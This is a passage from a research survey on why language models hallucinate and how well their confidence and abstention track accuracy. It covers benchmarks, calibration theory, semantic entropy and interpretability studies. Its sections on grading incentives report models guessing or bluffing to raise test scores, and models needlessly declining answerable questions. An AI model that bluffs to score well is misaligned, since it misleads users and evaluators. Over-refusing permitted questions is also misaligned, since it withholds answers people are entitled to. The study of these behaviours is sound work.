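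These results show that the overall leader isn't necessarily the best choice for legal questions, but they don't show that the leader in law is reliable. Artificial Analysis rescales the scores within each domain, so the best model in a field gets the top colour on the chart whether its net score is 50 or 5. In November 2025, the overall leader was right on 36% of questions and wrong on about 31%, so a model could lead a field and still be wrong nearly as often as it was right.

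The scores also depend partly on which questions happened to be chosen. Each domain had about 1,000 questions on average, and a different 1,000 could easily have moved a typical model's net score by five points, which is more than the leading model's score. Jackson and colleagues ran the full test ten times on several models and found almost no change, but repeating the same questions can't show how much scores would change with different ones. They released 600 of the questions publicly and warn against using that smaller set to compare domains or topics.

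There are other reasons not to treat a domain score as a measure of the quality of advice. Each answer on the test is a name, a date or a number, whereas a client with a legal problem needs someone to work out which facts matter. The team selected the questions to be hard, so a model's error rate on everyday health questions could be much lower. A system with search could also look up many of the answers, if it knows what to look for. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the announcement of the test, gives the example of a user who asks about "MCP" in a context that clearly means Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that doesn't know the term may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead and find the wrong pages.

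### Calibration within each field

AA-Omniscience records whether a model answered, but not how confident it was, so it can't show whether that confidence is accurate in each field. A single calibration figure can't show this either, because it may hide poor calibration in one field, as model A's figure did for law.

Suppose model E answers 100 law questions and 100 medical questions, giving 80% confidence every time. It gets 95 of the law questions and 65 of the medical questions right. Its overall accuracy is therefore 80%, and its expected calibration error across all 200 questions is 0, even though its confidence is 15 points too low in law and 15 points too high in medicine.

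Both mistakes lower E's score. At an error penalty of 3, the threshold for answering is 75%, so E answers everything. It gains 80 points on law and loses 40 on medicine. With the right confidence in each field, it would decline the medical questions and keep all 80 points. At a penalty of 9, the threshold is 90%, so E declines everything and scores 0, although its law answers would have earned 50 points. An overall correction to E's confidence can't help, because its confidence already matches its accuracy overall.

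A stricter test is to require calibration within groups. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced this idea in *Multicalibration*, out of concern that a prediction system could be accurate for a population as a whole and unfair to some of the people in it. For a language model, the groups can be kinds of question. Given a list of groups, the condition is:

P(correct | confidence = c and the question is in group g) = c, for every confidence c and every group g on the list

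Ordinary calibration is the special case where the list's only group contains every question. E passes that test but fails if law or medicine is added to the list.

The groups may overlap, which is useful because a real question can belong to several. For example, a question in Spanish about the dose of a child's medicine belongs to the groups for Spanish, children's health and drug doses, and the system's confidence has to be right for all three. Ballantyne's hybridized questions, such as whether to retire early because of an illness, can also belong to several groups.

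Whether a check reveals a weakness depends on how the questions are grouped. Suppose E answers 95% of questions correctly for law in English and medicine in Spanish, but only 65% for law in Spanish and medicine in English. If all four kinds of question are equally common, E is right on 80% of questions in each field and 80% in each language. Separate checks by field and by language would therefore miss the problem, which shows up only when each combination of field and language is checked.

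A developer can repair confidence of this kind step by step. The procedure looks for a group and a confidence level at which the stated confidence is too far from the observed accuracy, moves the confidence there to match the accuracy, and repeats until no large gap remains. With overlapping groups, fixing one can disturb another, so it isn't obvious that the process ever ends. It does, because each step improves the Brier score. If a share m of all answers has an average gap of d, moving their confidence by d lowers the Brier score by:

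m × d²

For E's medical answers, this is 0.5 × 0.15² = 0.01125, and correcting both the medical and law answers lowers the score from 0.16 to 0.1375. Each step lowers the Brier score by at least a fixed amount, and the score can't fall below zero, so the number of steps is limited.

The main difficulty is the number of labelled questions required. With 42 topics and ten levels of confidence, there are 420 combinations to check, and a test of 6,000 questions would supply only about 14 for each. If the true accuracy in one combination were 80%, an estimate from 14 questions could be off by 20 points. Estimating it to within five points takes about 250 questions, or more than 100,000 for the whole table. Broader groups need far fewer questions, but they may average a weak topic with a strong one, which is how E's problem arose.

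### Specialist models

If a general model is unreliable in medicine, an obvious remedy is to use a medical model. Specialising helps people a lot on questions with known answers, as the human scores on GPQA showed. But a human specialist has usually spent years on one field, whereas developers often make a specialist model by giving a general one some extra training.

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared the general model Llama 3.1 8B with UltraMedical, a version trained further on medical text. In one task, the models read a sentence from a patient's notes and chose the right definition of a medical term from five options. The general model got 76% right and the medical model 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the other task, the models decided whether a term was jargon that a layperson probably wouldn't understand. The general model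 got 59% right and the medical model 53%, while guessing would have got 50%.

The medical model was also more overconfident on both tasks. On the second task, among the questions that only one of the two models got right, the medical model made 368 mistakes, and in 367 of them it called an ordinary term jargon. The general model made 197 mistakes, and in nearly all of them it called jargon an ordinary term. The extra training seems to have taught the medical model to treat words in a clinical note as technical, without helping it tell which ones were.

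Keng and Sun then adjusted how much each internal part of the medical model contributed to its output, and this closed the gap. That suggests the extra training had changed how much the model's knowledge affected its output, without erasing any of it. The result shows that a model labelled as medical still needs to be tested. It can't settle whether specialist models are better in general, because it comes from one pair of small models and choosing definitions is a small part of medicine.

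A specialist model could be easier to make trustworthy than a general one, even if it is no more accurate. Its developers need labelled questions from only one field, and they can have it decline everything else. Users would also know from its name what to ask it, as they do with a paediatrician.

### Borrowing a correction from another subject

Developers who lack labelled questions in one field may hope to calibrate a model on another and carry the result over. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* with five open models and three sets of questions: the MMLU exam, SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions).

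They fitted an S-shaped correction to the confidence scores on one set, then applied it to all three and had a language model reword each answer to express the corrected confidence. Other models judged how confident the wording sounded. The table shows how much the calibration error fell, on average across the five models, when the confidence came from how often a model's repeated answers agreed in meaning:

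| Correction fitted on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 31% | 34% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 30% | 59% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 62% | 57% | 45% |

Every correction borrowed from another set helped, and two of them did better than the correction fitted on the set itself. Yeh and colleagues explain that the method learns a stronger correction from a set with a strong bias than from one with only a slight bias. But they add that, for a borrowed correction to help, the confidence must be wrong in the same direction on both sets.

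Model E doesn't meet that condition. A correction fitted on its medical answers would correctly lower 80% to 65% for medicine. On law, where E is right 95% of the time, the same correction would widen the gap from 15 points to 30. The three sets in the experiment also differ more in format than in field, so the results can't show whether confidence transfers from law to medicine. And a smaller average gap doesn't guarantee good decisions about when to answer. In Moon's experiments, a threshold calibrated on one set of trivia questions did worse on a different set than a plain instruction to abstain.

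### Other languages

Models can also answer the same question less accurately in one language than in another. Stanford HAI reports that a model developed in the region outscored GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on an Arabic test, so specialising did help here. On a Slovenian test of common-sense reasoning, several leading models lost nearly half their accuracy when the questions were in a regional dialect instead of the standard language.

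These figures measure accuracy, and few tests cover whether the models' confidence fell with it. AA-Omniscience is entirely in English, and many of its sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. Artificial Analysis also publishes a multilingual index for 16 languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese, but it uses multiple-choice questions and counts only right answers. A model that declines a question in Yoruba therefore gets the same score as one that confidently picks a wrong option.

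The gap matters most to people whose language the developers didn't test. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in both standard Slovenian and a dialect, but is right 90% of the time in the standard language and 45% of the time in the dialect. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, people who ask in the standard language gain an average of 0.6 points per answer. People who ask the same questions in the dialect lose an average of 1.2, and the reported confidence doesn't warn them.

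## Why language models guess

Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience, gave wrong answers to more than two thirds of the questions it didn't get right, even though it had been told that admitting ignorance was better. According to Kalai and colleagues, models guess partly because pretraining makes some false statements likely even if every sentence in the training text is true. They argue that later training could remove most of these errors, but developers choose between models largely by their scores on tests that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Their paper appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes some of these models.

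### Writing a true sentence and recognising one

The first part starts from a simpler task than writing. Someone mixes true statements from the training text with an equal number of plausible false ones, picked at random, and a program has to label each statement valid or invalid. Any language model can do the labelling, because it gives every text a probability. It labels a text valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false texts, and invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

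err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is false, err_iiv is the share of labels it gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and |V| is the number of valid texts. So a model that can't tell true statements from false ones will also write false ones, at about twice the rate of its labeling errors.

The factor of two comes from the two kinds of wrong label. If the model labels a false text valid, it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|. That text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the labelling test, so the model writes it at least twice as often as it appears there.

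The other kind of error is a true text that the model labels invalid. Suppose such texts make up 20% of the training text, and therefore 10% of the test. If the model's output resembles its training text, about 20% of that output will also be texts with probabilities below the cut-off. Nearly all of these will be false, because there are few true texts and each has a tiny probability.

The correction |V|/|E| allows for true statements that the model produces by luck. It is small for birthdays, which have one right date and 364 wrong ones. For a true-or-false question it is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

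The other correction, δ, measures how far the model's output departs from its training text. It is the difference between the share of the output above the cut-off and the share of the training text above it. Kalai and colleagues expect it to be small after pretraining, which minimises a loss:

loss = average of −log p̂(x) over the training texts x

where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to x. If one multiplies all the probabilities above the cut-off by a common factor and rescales the total to 1, the loss changes at a rate of exactly δ. So if δ were large, this simple adjustment would lower the loss, and training should already have made it.

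An unlisted birthday illustrates the bound. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, each gets 1/365, just under the cut-off of 1/364, so the model labels every date invalid. That label is wrong for the true date, which makes up half the test, and right for the others, so err_iiv is one half. Since no date is above the cut-off, δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

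Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration, but δ doesn't compare confidence with accuracy. Suppose a model knows the birthdays of 80% of the people it is asked about and says "I don't know" for the rest, while its training text always gives a date. All of the model's output is above the cut-off, but only 80% of the training text is, so δ is 0.2. This model never errs, and its confidence in the dates it gives can match its accuracy perfectly. It counts as miscalibrated by this measure only because it says "I don't know" more often than the phrase appears in its training text.

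### Facts that appear once

Birthdays follow no pattern, so knowing a thousand of them doesn't help anyone work out another. For facts like this, Kalai and colleagues relate the error rate to the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that the training examples answer exactly once, divided by the number of examples.

The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who wanted to estimate how much a sample had missed. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting is of a new species is about a fifth. Likewise, suppose the training text mentions birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. This share, the singleton rate, is 20%, so about 20% of further mentions would be for people whose birthdays aren't in the text. A model whose output resembles that text will make up birthdays for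 such people about as often.

The number of people mentioned once indicates how many birthdays are missing from the training data altogether. The model may have memorised the birthdays of those mentioned once, so its errors need not be about them.

With probability at least 99%, the full bound is:

err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples, and min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. In the example, the second term lowers the floor by about half a percentage point and the third by about one and a half, which leaves 18%, less δ. With only a million examples, the floor would be below 8%. Kalai and colleagues leave out the subtracted terms when they say that a 20% singleton rate means errors on at least 20% of birthday facts. They also describe a calibrated learner whose error rate is at most about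 the singleton rate, so the bound can't be much higher.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove these errors. The proof by Kalai and colleagues covers text in which some questions are answered only part of the time. Suppose 30% of the birthday questions in the text are answered with "I don't know." When asked about people who don't appear in the text, their learner also answers "I don't know" 30% of the time and invents a date the other 70%. It copies that rate from the text, regardless of whether it has seen the answer.

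Country capitals all appear many times in the training data, so their singleton rate is zero. The formula therefore sets no minimum error rate for them, and models do rarely get capitals wrong.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on small, controllable models that predict each word from the one before. They trained the models on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of one-off statements rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%, in the direction the theory predicts. The false share stayed well below the one-off share, which is consistent with the theory because miscalibration rose too.

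They also deliberately increased miscalibration by repeating 5% of a set of invented biographies ten times late in the training of T5-Small, a small language model from Google. False statements fell by roughly 40%, although the singleton rate stayed the same. But in two versions of OpenAI's old GPT-2, late repetition increased false statements, and early repetition reduced them by only 8–10%. All these models are tiny by current standards. The journal's two listed reviewers were Kalai and Vempala, who developed the theory, so a test by people with less stake in it would be welcome.

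### When the fact is there but the model is poor

Models have often invented book and article references, which is hard to explain by facts that appear only once in the training data. Publications usually appear in many places, such as web pages, CVs and other papers' reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models make these errors because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. This fits the general bound, under which anything that makes true and false statements hard to tell apart leads to errors. It also means that a low singleton rate does not guarantee accuracy.

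Letter counting is a clearer case of a poor representation. In ten trials described in OpenAI's preprint, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Other chatbots gave answers as high as 7. The model receives the word in pieces such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out first and found the one D.

Some errors are provably unavoidable for a trigram model, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…", it uses only "out of" both times, so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If both sentences are equally common and these are the only two endings, it must be wrong at least half the time. More training text wouldn't help, but a model that uses earlier words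 in the sentence could avoid the error.

The preprint lists other causes familiar from ordinary classification. Training text contains falsehoods, which models repeat. Some questions, such as what an encrypted message says, take too much computation for any system. Others are unlike anything in the training text. For example, a model that has seen many comparisons of light and heavy things may answer wrongly when asked whether a pound of feathers weighs less than a pound of lead.

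### Tests that reward a guess

Developers can train a pretrained model to decline to answer, so the first part of the explanation can't account for guessing in finished products. The second part is about how people grade those products. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and an abstention score 0, there is no penalty for errors. By Chow's rule, any guess with some chance of being right then has a higher expected score than abstaining, and a guess with no chance scores the same.

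OpenAI's article gives the example of guessing "September 10" for an unknown birthday, which has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Across 3,650 such questions, a model that guesses would score about 10 points and make about 3,640 false claims. A model that always answers "I don't know" would score zero and rank lower. Web search doesn't change this, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search fails.

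To see how common such grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from four influential leaderboards in June 2025. They included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields). Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some issues, which may include hallucinations, gets 5 or 6. Saying "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer with invented details.

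The survey covered ten popular tests, not a random sample, and describes testing as of mid-2025. AA-Omniscience, which penalises wrong answers, came out in November 2025. Humanity's Last Exam reported a separate calibration error, but this can't replace a penalty for wrong answers, because a well-calibrated model may still get most questions wrong.

Kalai and colleagues also reran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, once with the plain questions and once with a statement that wrong answers cost nothing, so the model should make its best guess:

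| Model | Question | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Plain | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Plain | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

As in OpenAI's earlier figures, o4-mini comes first on the plain questions if only right answers count, even though it makes far more errors. If each error took off one point, GPT-5-mini would score −4.8 and o4-mini −56.2.

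The other two rows are more revealing. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and came out slightly ahead, so it had been behind only because it was declining. Those extra answers were also poor. Guessing raised its right answers by about 6 points and its wrong answers by about 56, or roughly one right answer for every ten wrong ones. Most of its abstentions had been sensible. (The proposal to state the scoring in the question is a remedy for tests, and belongs with their design.)

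### What raters and reward models prefer

Human ratings can also reward confident replies, even when no public test does. In post-training, people often compare two replies and pick the better one. Developers then train a second program, called a reward model, to predict those choices, and use its scores to train the chatbot. If raters dislike "I'm not sure", the chatbot learns to avoid saying it.

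Two papers from 2024 found a preference for confident answers. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined sets of human choices that developers use to train models and found a bias against wording that expresses uncertainty. Leng, Huang and colleagues, in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found that reward models favoured replies with high stated confidence regardless of their quality. An earlier result from OpenAI is consistent with these findings. A chart in its preprint shows that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and much less so after reinforcement learning, but the chart can't separate the effect of raters from everything else in that stage.

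This pressure doesn't always determine how a model behaves. The same preprint cites evidence that training on human preferences reduces some false statements, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can recognise many of those, but few would notice a wrong birthday. GPT-5-mini's 63% abstention rate also shows that a finished model can decline to answer often. But one model's behaviour doesn't show whether raters' preferences have changed, and neither 2024 paper covers the current generation of reward models.

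Automatic grading can further encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics, so a bluff can earn credit even when it is false.

### How far the explanation reaches

Results like these don't show that hallucination is inevitable, though people often read them that way. OpenAI's preprint gives a simple counterexample, a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers that says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, and it avoids the bound because its output looks nothing like ordinary text. Under the bound, a model can't both imitate its training text closely and avoid errors about facts it can't know, but developers can give up some of the imitation to avoid such errors.

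A model also doesn't need to be very large to decline questions well. OpenAI's article gives the example of a small model with no ability in Māori, which can answer "I don't know" to any question in that language. The task is harder for a model with some ability in Māori, because it has to estimate whether its answer is likely to be right.

The result on one-off facts also assumes that unseen facts can't be inferred. That fits birthdays, but not all of medicine or science. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, examine the 2024 proof by Kalai and Vempala from which the birthday result grew. The proof assumes that every statement missing from the training text is equally likely to be true. They show that, under this assumption, a model has essentially no chance of stating a new truth. But a model that has learned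 how numbers work can tell that 2.345754 is less than 8.754 without having seen that pair.

They therefore add a group of unseen statements that the training text makes plausible but doesn't settle. A model that asserts such statements can expect one false claim per discovery if each statement has a 50% chance of being true, and nine if each has a 10% chance. In experiments on new materials and DNA sequences, models trained on more one-off facts made more correct predictions about cases they hadn't seen. So a system that declined to answer whenever a fact was missing from its training text would also withhold some useful inferences. It should instead offer these and label them as conjectures.

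*Innovation* (2026) finds that the 2024 proof also depends on assuming that unseen facts have similar probabilities. Without this assumption, the guaranteed minimum error rate vanishes once the training text is large enough. Real models may still make errors at that point, but calibration alone doesn't establish the link between one-off facts and the error rate.

The argument about tests shows that guessing raises scores under common grading rules, but not how much those rules influenced any particular model. Kalai and colleagues say that developers optimise for scores when choosing data, designs and training methods, which is plausible. But developers also write internal tests, where they can penalise errors even if errors carry no penalty on public leaderboards.

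Hallucination rates vary widely between companies, which suggests that these private choices matter a lot. On the original AA-Omniscience test, GPT-5.4's rate was about four times that of one version of Grok 4.20. Public leaderboards can't explain the difference, because both developers faced the same ones.

When told to guess on SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so greater knowledge can't explain why GPT-5-mini made so many fewer errors on the plain questions. It declined to answer more of them, but it guessed when the question said that errors carried no penalty. This behavior most likely comes from post-training, though comparing two finished models can't identify the step responsible. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower than o4-mini on plain accuracy, so a developer can choose to resist the incentive to guess.

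## Whether a model can tell what it knows

Abstaining helps only if a model declines questions it would otherwise get wrong, as GPT-5-mini mostly did on SimpleQA. That model must have had some signal that separated the questions it could answer from the ones it couldn't. The signal might be an estimate of whether its answer is correct, or something cruder, such as whether the names in the question are familiar. Familiarity would be misleading whenever the model recognizes a name but can't supply the fact.

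### Five ways to get a confidence out of a model

The simplest signal is the probability that the model gives to the words of its answer. On a multiple-choice question, this is the probability of the chosen option. The model computes it from a raw score z for each option, and the result is often too close to 1. Developers can soften it by dividing every score by a constant τ, called the temperature:

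P(option i) = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used temperature scaling to correct the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4o on SimpleQA questions that they had turned into multiple choice. A temperature of 4.1 worked best. When two options have scores 4.1 apart, this lowers the confidence in the higher-scoring one from 98% to 73%. The corrected confidence had an AUROC of 0.90, which is very good, but some of the wrong options were easy to rule out, such as "Golden Gate" for the winner of an engineering award.

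Free text is harder, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer but the model splits its probability between them. A model that is sure of a fact can look unsure if it has many ways to phrase it. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues avoid this problem in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024) by measuring how much repeated answers agree in meaning. They ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the wording, and group the answers. Two answers go in the same group only if each implies the other, which a second language model judges. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes grouping the answers one at a time, with each new answer joining an existing group or starting its own.

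The simplest version then counts the answers in each group. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is:

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

*HalluScan* (2026) also divides this by the highest value it could take, so that the result runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a program asks ten times what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The right answer is a mutated protein called KRAS G12C, and a model may sometimes say G12D instead:

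| Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Divided by ln 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All G12C | 0 | 0 |
| Seven G12C, three G12D | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Ten different targets | 2.30 | 1 |

The grouping can wrongly separate answers that don't contradict each other. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, Llama 2 was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1 October 1998" twice and "1998" once. The year alone doesn't imply the full date, so the answers form two groups. Their entropy is 0.64, slightly more than in the second row of the table.

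Averaged over 30 combinations of older models and tasks, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with about 0.69 for entropy based on the exact words. Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model makes every time, because ten identical wrong answers have an entropy of 0. It also takes a lot of computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) notes that the number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of answers, so ten answers may need up to 45 comparisons. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that small changes to a model can shift the probabilities of its answers a lot, which makes the entropy unreliable. Counting answers avoids using those probabilities directly, but the counts still depend on them.

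Asking the model directly takes less compute. Kadavath and colleagues introduced two questions for this in 2022. For P(True), the model is shown a question with its own answer and asked whether the answer is true. For P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", the model is asked whether it knows the answer before it gives one. Kadavath and colleagues trained an extra output for P(IK), but Moon asks the model in the prompt. For both questions, Moon uses the probability of the option letter for "yes" instead of the letter the model writes, and averages over both orders of the options to cancel any preference for one letter.

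*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reports that Kadavath and colleagues found models judged their own answers poorly at first but much better after seeing up to 20 worked examples. In the tests by Farquhar and colleagues, P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.70 and seemed to improve with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller in current models. But its raw value isn't a probability of being right. Moon found that on OLMo 3 and similar small open models, withholding answers with a raw P(True) below 75% scored worse than declining to answer anything.

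A model can also state its confidence as a percentage, the only one of these signals that an ordinary user can get by typing a question. But the models Moon tested stated near certainty almost every time. Training can make the percentages less informative. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B three times to state a confidence that matched its estimated chance of being right, and two of the resulting models stated 29% for nearly every answer. This reduced their average overconfidence, but their percentages barely distinguished good answers from bad ones. The same training on Qwen2.5-7B produced varied percentages.

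The last signal is a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes while processing text. In the simplest design, the probe multiplies each activation h by a weight w, adds the results and a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training finds the probe weights that best separate right answers from wrong ones on labelled questions. *ShED-HD* (2025) describes a variant that predicts from a single answer whether the semantic entropy would be high or low, so once the probe is trained, the model doesn't have to answer ten times. A probe's success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

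### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Researchers find out what a model uses to produce its answers by changing its activations and seeing how the answers change. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) did this with Google's Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. It used sparse autoencoders, programs that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. Each feature is a direction in the activations, and many correspond to a recognisable idea.

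They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if a model got at least two facts about it right, as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and left out the rest. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The feature for unknown names responded to an invented player, "Wilson Brown", and an invented Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine", but not to LeBron James or "Yellow Submarine". The same features worked for all four kinds of name. The feature for unknown names was also more active on songs released after the models were trained.

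Ferrando and colleagues then altered the features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and asked it 100 questions about unknown names of each kind. Adding the feature for unknown names made the model decline almost every question, and it also declined to answer about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline far less often. Adding the feature for known names made it decline slightly less often, and in one example it replaced a correct "I don't know" about Wilson Brown with an invented answer. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. The changes were also about twice the size of the activations they were added to, although Ferrando and colleagues compared them with random features of the same strength.

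These features affect recall as well as abstention. Some parts of the model gather facts about a name by attending to it, and adding the feature for unknown names reduced that attention. When Ferrando and colleagues asked the model questions such as "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?", it tended towards "yes" even for unknown names. So the model's answer to a question about its knowledge can be worse evidence than its activations.

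Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to decline questions by default. Features linked to its role as an assistant activate features that represent being unable to answer, and the model treats names as unfamiliar until something indicates otherwise. When a question mentions Michael Jordan, features that represent him suppress this default and the model answers. Changing these features can make Haiku act as if it knows things it doesn't, or as if it doesn't know things it does.

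The default can also switch off at the wrong time. When asked for a paper by a particular researcher, Haiku recognised the name, which seems to have suppressed the default, and it made up an answer. This is one hand-picked case in an old model, but it is the mistake we would expect from a familiarity signal.

### Why the signal to abstain can lose

A model may detect a good reason to abstain and still answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters for the parts responsible. They used answerable and unanswerable questions from three datasets. Some of the unanswerable questions had no definite answer, and others came with documents that didn't settle the answer.

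Just before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible word a score. Nguyen and colleagues subtracted the highest score among words that begin an abstention from the highest score among all other words. The resulting margin predicts whether the model will answer (positive) or abstain (negative), and it was correct in about 98% of cases.

To find the parts that control this margin, they attached a dial to each attention head, which moves information between words, and each MLP, which processes one position at a time. They trained the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then pushed every dial toward open in one run and toward closed in another. Most dials moved as pushed. Those that didn't marked the parts that control the margin, typically about 5% of the total.

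Parts that promote answering tended to come earlier in the model, and parts that promote abstaining came later. Strengthening either kind up to threefold shifted the balance:

| Parts strengthened | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 32% |
| Those promoting an answer | 42% | 21% |
| Those promoting abstention | 20% | 42% |

When Nguyen and colleagues strengthened the parts of the model that promote an answer much further, needless abstention almost disappeared. Even when they strengthened the parts that promote abstention a thousandfold, the model still answered some unanswerable questions. They conclude that abstention is a late correction, often too weak to overturn the earlier push towards an answer.

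Removing parts gave less clear results. Without the abstention parts, models mostly switched from abstaining to answering, as expected. But removing the parts that promote an answer also made models answer more, and made the margin much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. Its AUROC fell by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 after removing random parts. So the parts that promote an answer also carry much of the information about whether there is one.

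A small network trained on the outputs of these parts separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.78 for the margin. This supports the idea that the models' activations contain more information than their decisions use. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of about 0.53, barely better than chance, but the comparison is a little unfair because a model that replies "nobody knows" ten times has an entropy of 0.

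The study covers recognising questions that have no answer, but not wrong answers to answerable questions. A model could therefore be excellent at this task and still be unable to tell whether the birthday it gives for someone is correct.

### Whether confidence causes abstention

Kumaran and colleagues measured GPT-4o's confidence on 1,000 answerable multiple-choice questions with no way to abstain, then asked the same questions again with abstention as a fifth option. Confidence from the first round predicted abstention in the second much better than the question's difficulty, its topic or how easily a search could find relevant text. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

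But GPT-4o chose poorly when to abstain. It got 64% of the questions right when it had to answer. With the fifth option, it got 30% right and 13% wrong, and abstained on the other 57%. It lost about three right answers for every two wrong ones it avoided, which is only slightly better than declining at random. A rough calculation from the AUROC of 0.90 suggests that if it had answered the same number of questions, but chosen those where its confidence was highest, more than 90% of its answers would have been right, instead of 69%. This may be partly because the prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although they all did.

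To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues altered the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activations over 25 questions it had answered correctly with high confidence and over 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence, then subtracted the second average from the first. On 500 new questions, they added this difference to the model's activations to make it more confident, or subtracted it to make it less confident. The model abstained 28% of the time with no change, 66.5% with the largest subtraction and 7% with the largest addition.

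A statistical breakdown attributed 67% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in how the model turned confidence into a decision. But the experiment is partly circular. Kumaran and colleagues defined a confident question by how far the model's confidence in its best answer exceeded its confidence in the option to abstain, and they counted a fall in its confidence in abstaining as part of the change in confidence. A push that lowers the probability of choosing "abstain" will naturally make the model abstain less. A better test would build the push from the first round of questions, which had no option to abstain.

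The experiment also shows that Gemma's confidence had little to do with whether it was right. As the push moved from one extreme to the other, the share of questions Gemma answered rose from 33.5% to 93%, while its accuracy on them fell only from 59% to 54%. About half of the extra answers were correct. A probe on the model's activations predicted correctness with an AUROC of just 0.59, about the same as the probabilities of its answers did, and found no further information about correctness that influenced abstention.

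Kumaran and colleagues also asked four models to rate their confidence in words, from "no chance" to "almost certain". These ratings were worse than the answer probabilities at identifying right answers, but they helped predict abstention even after accounting for those probabilities. So abstention seems to draw on at least two partly separate signals.

### After post-training and longer reasoning

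GPT-4 became less well calibrated during post-training, but a poorly calibrated model can still have the underlying information. Moon compared successive stages of four open models on multiple-choice questions. Training on human or artificial preferences raised overconfidence by about nine percentage points on average and left accuracy nearly unchanged. After a temperature correction, calibration and AUROC were almost the same as before preference training. Kadavath and colleagues had similarly found in 2022 that adjusting a single temperature was enough to repair the calibration of models trained on human feedback.

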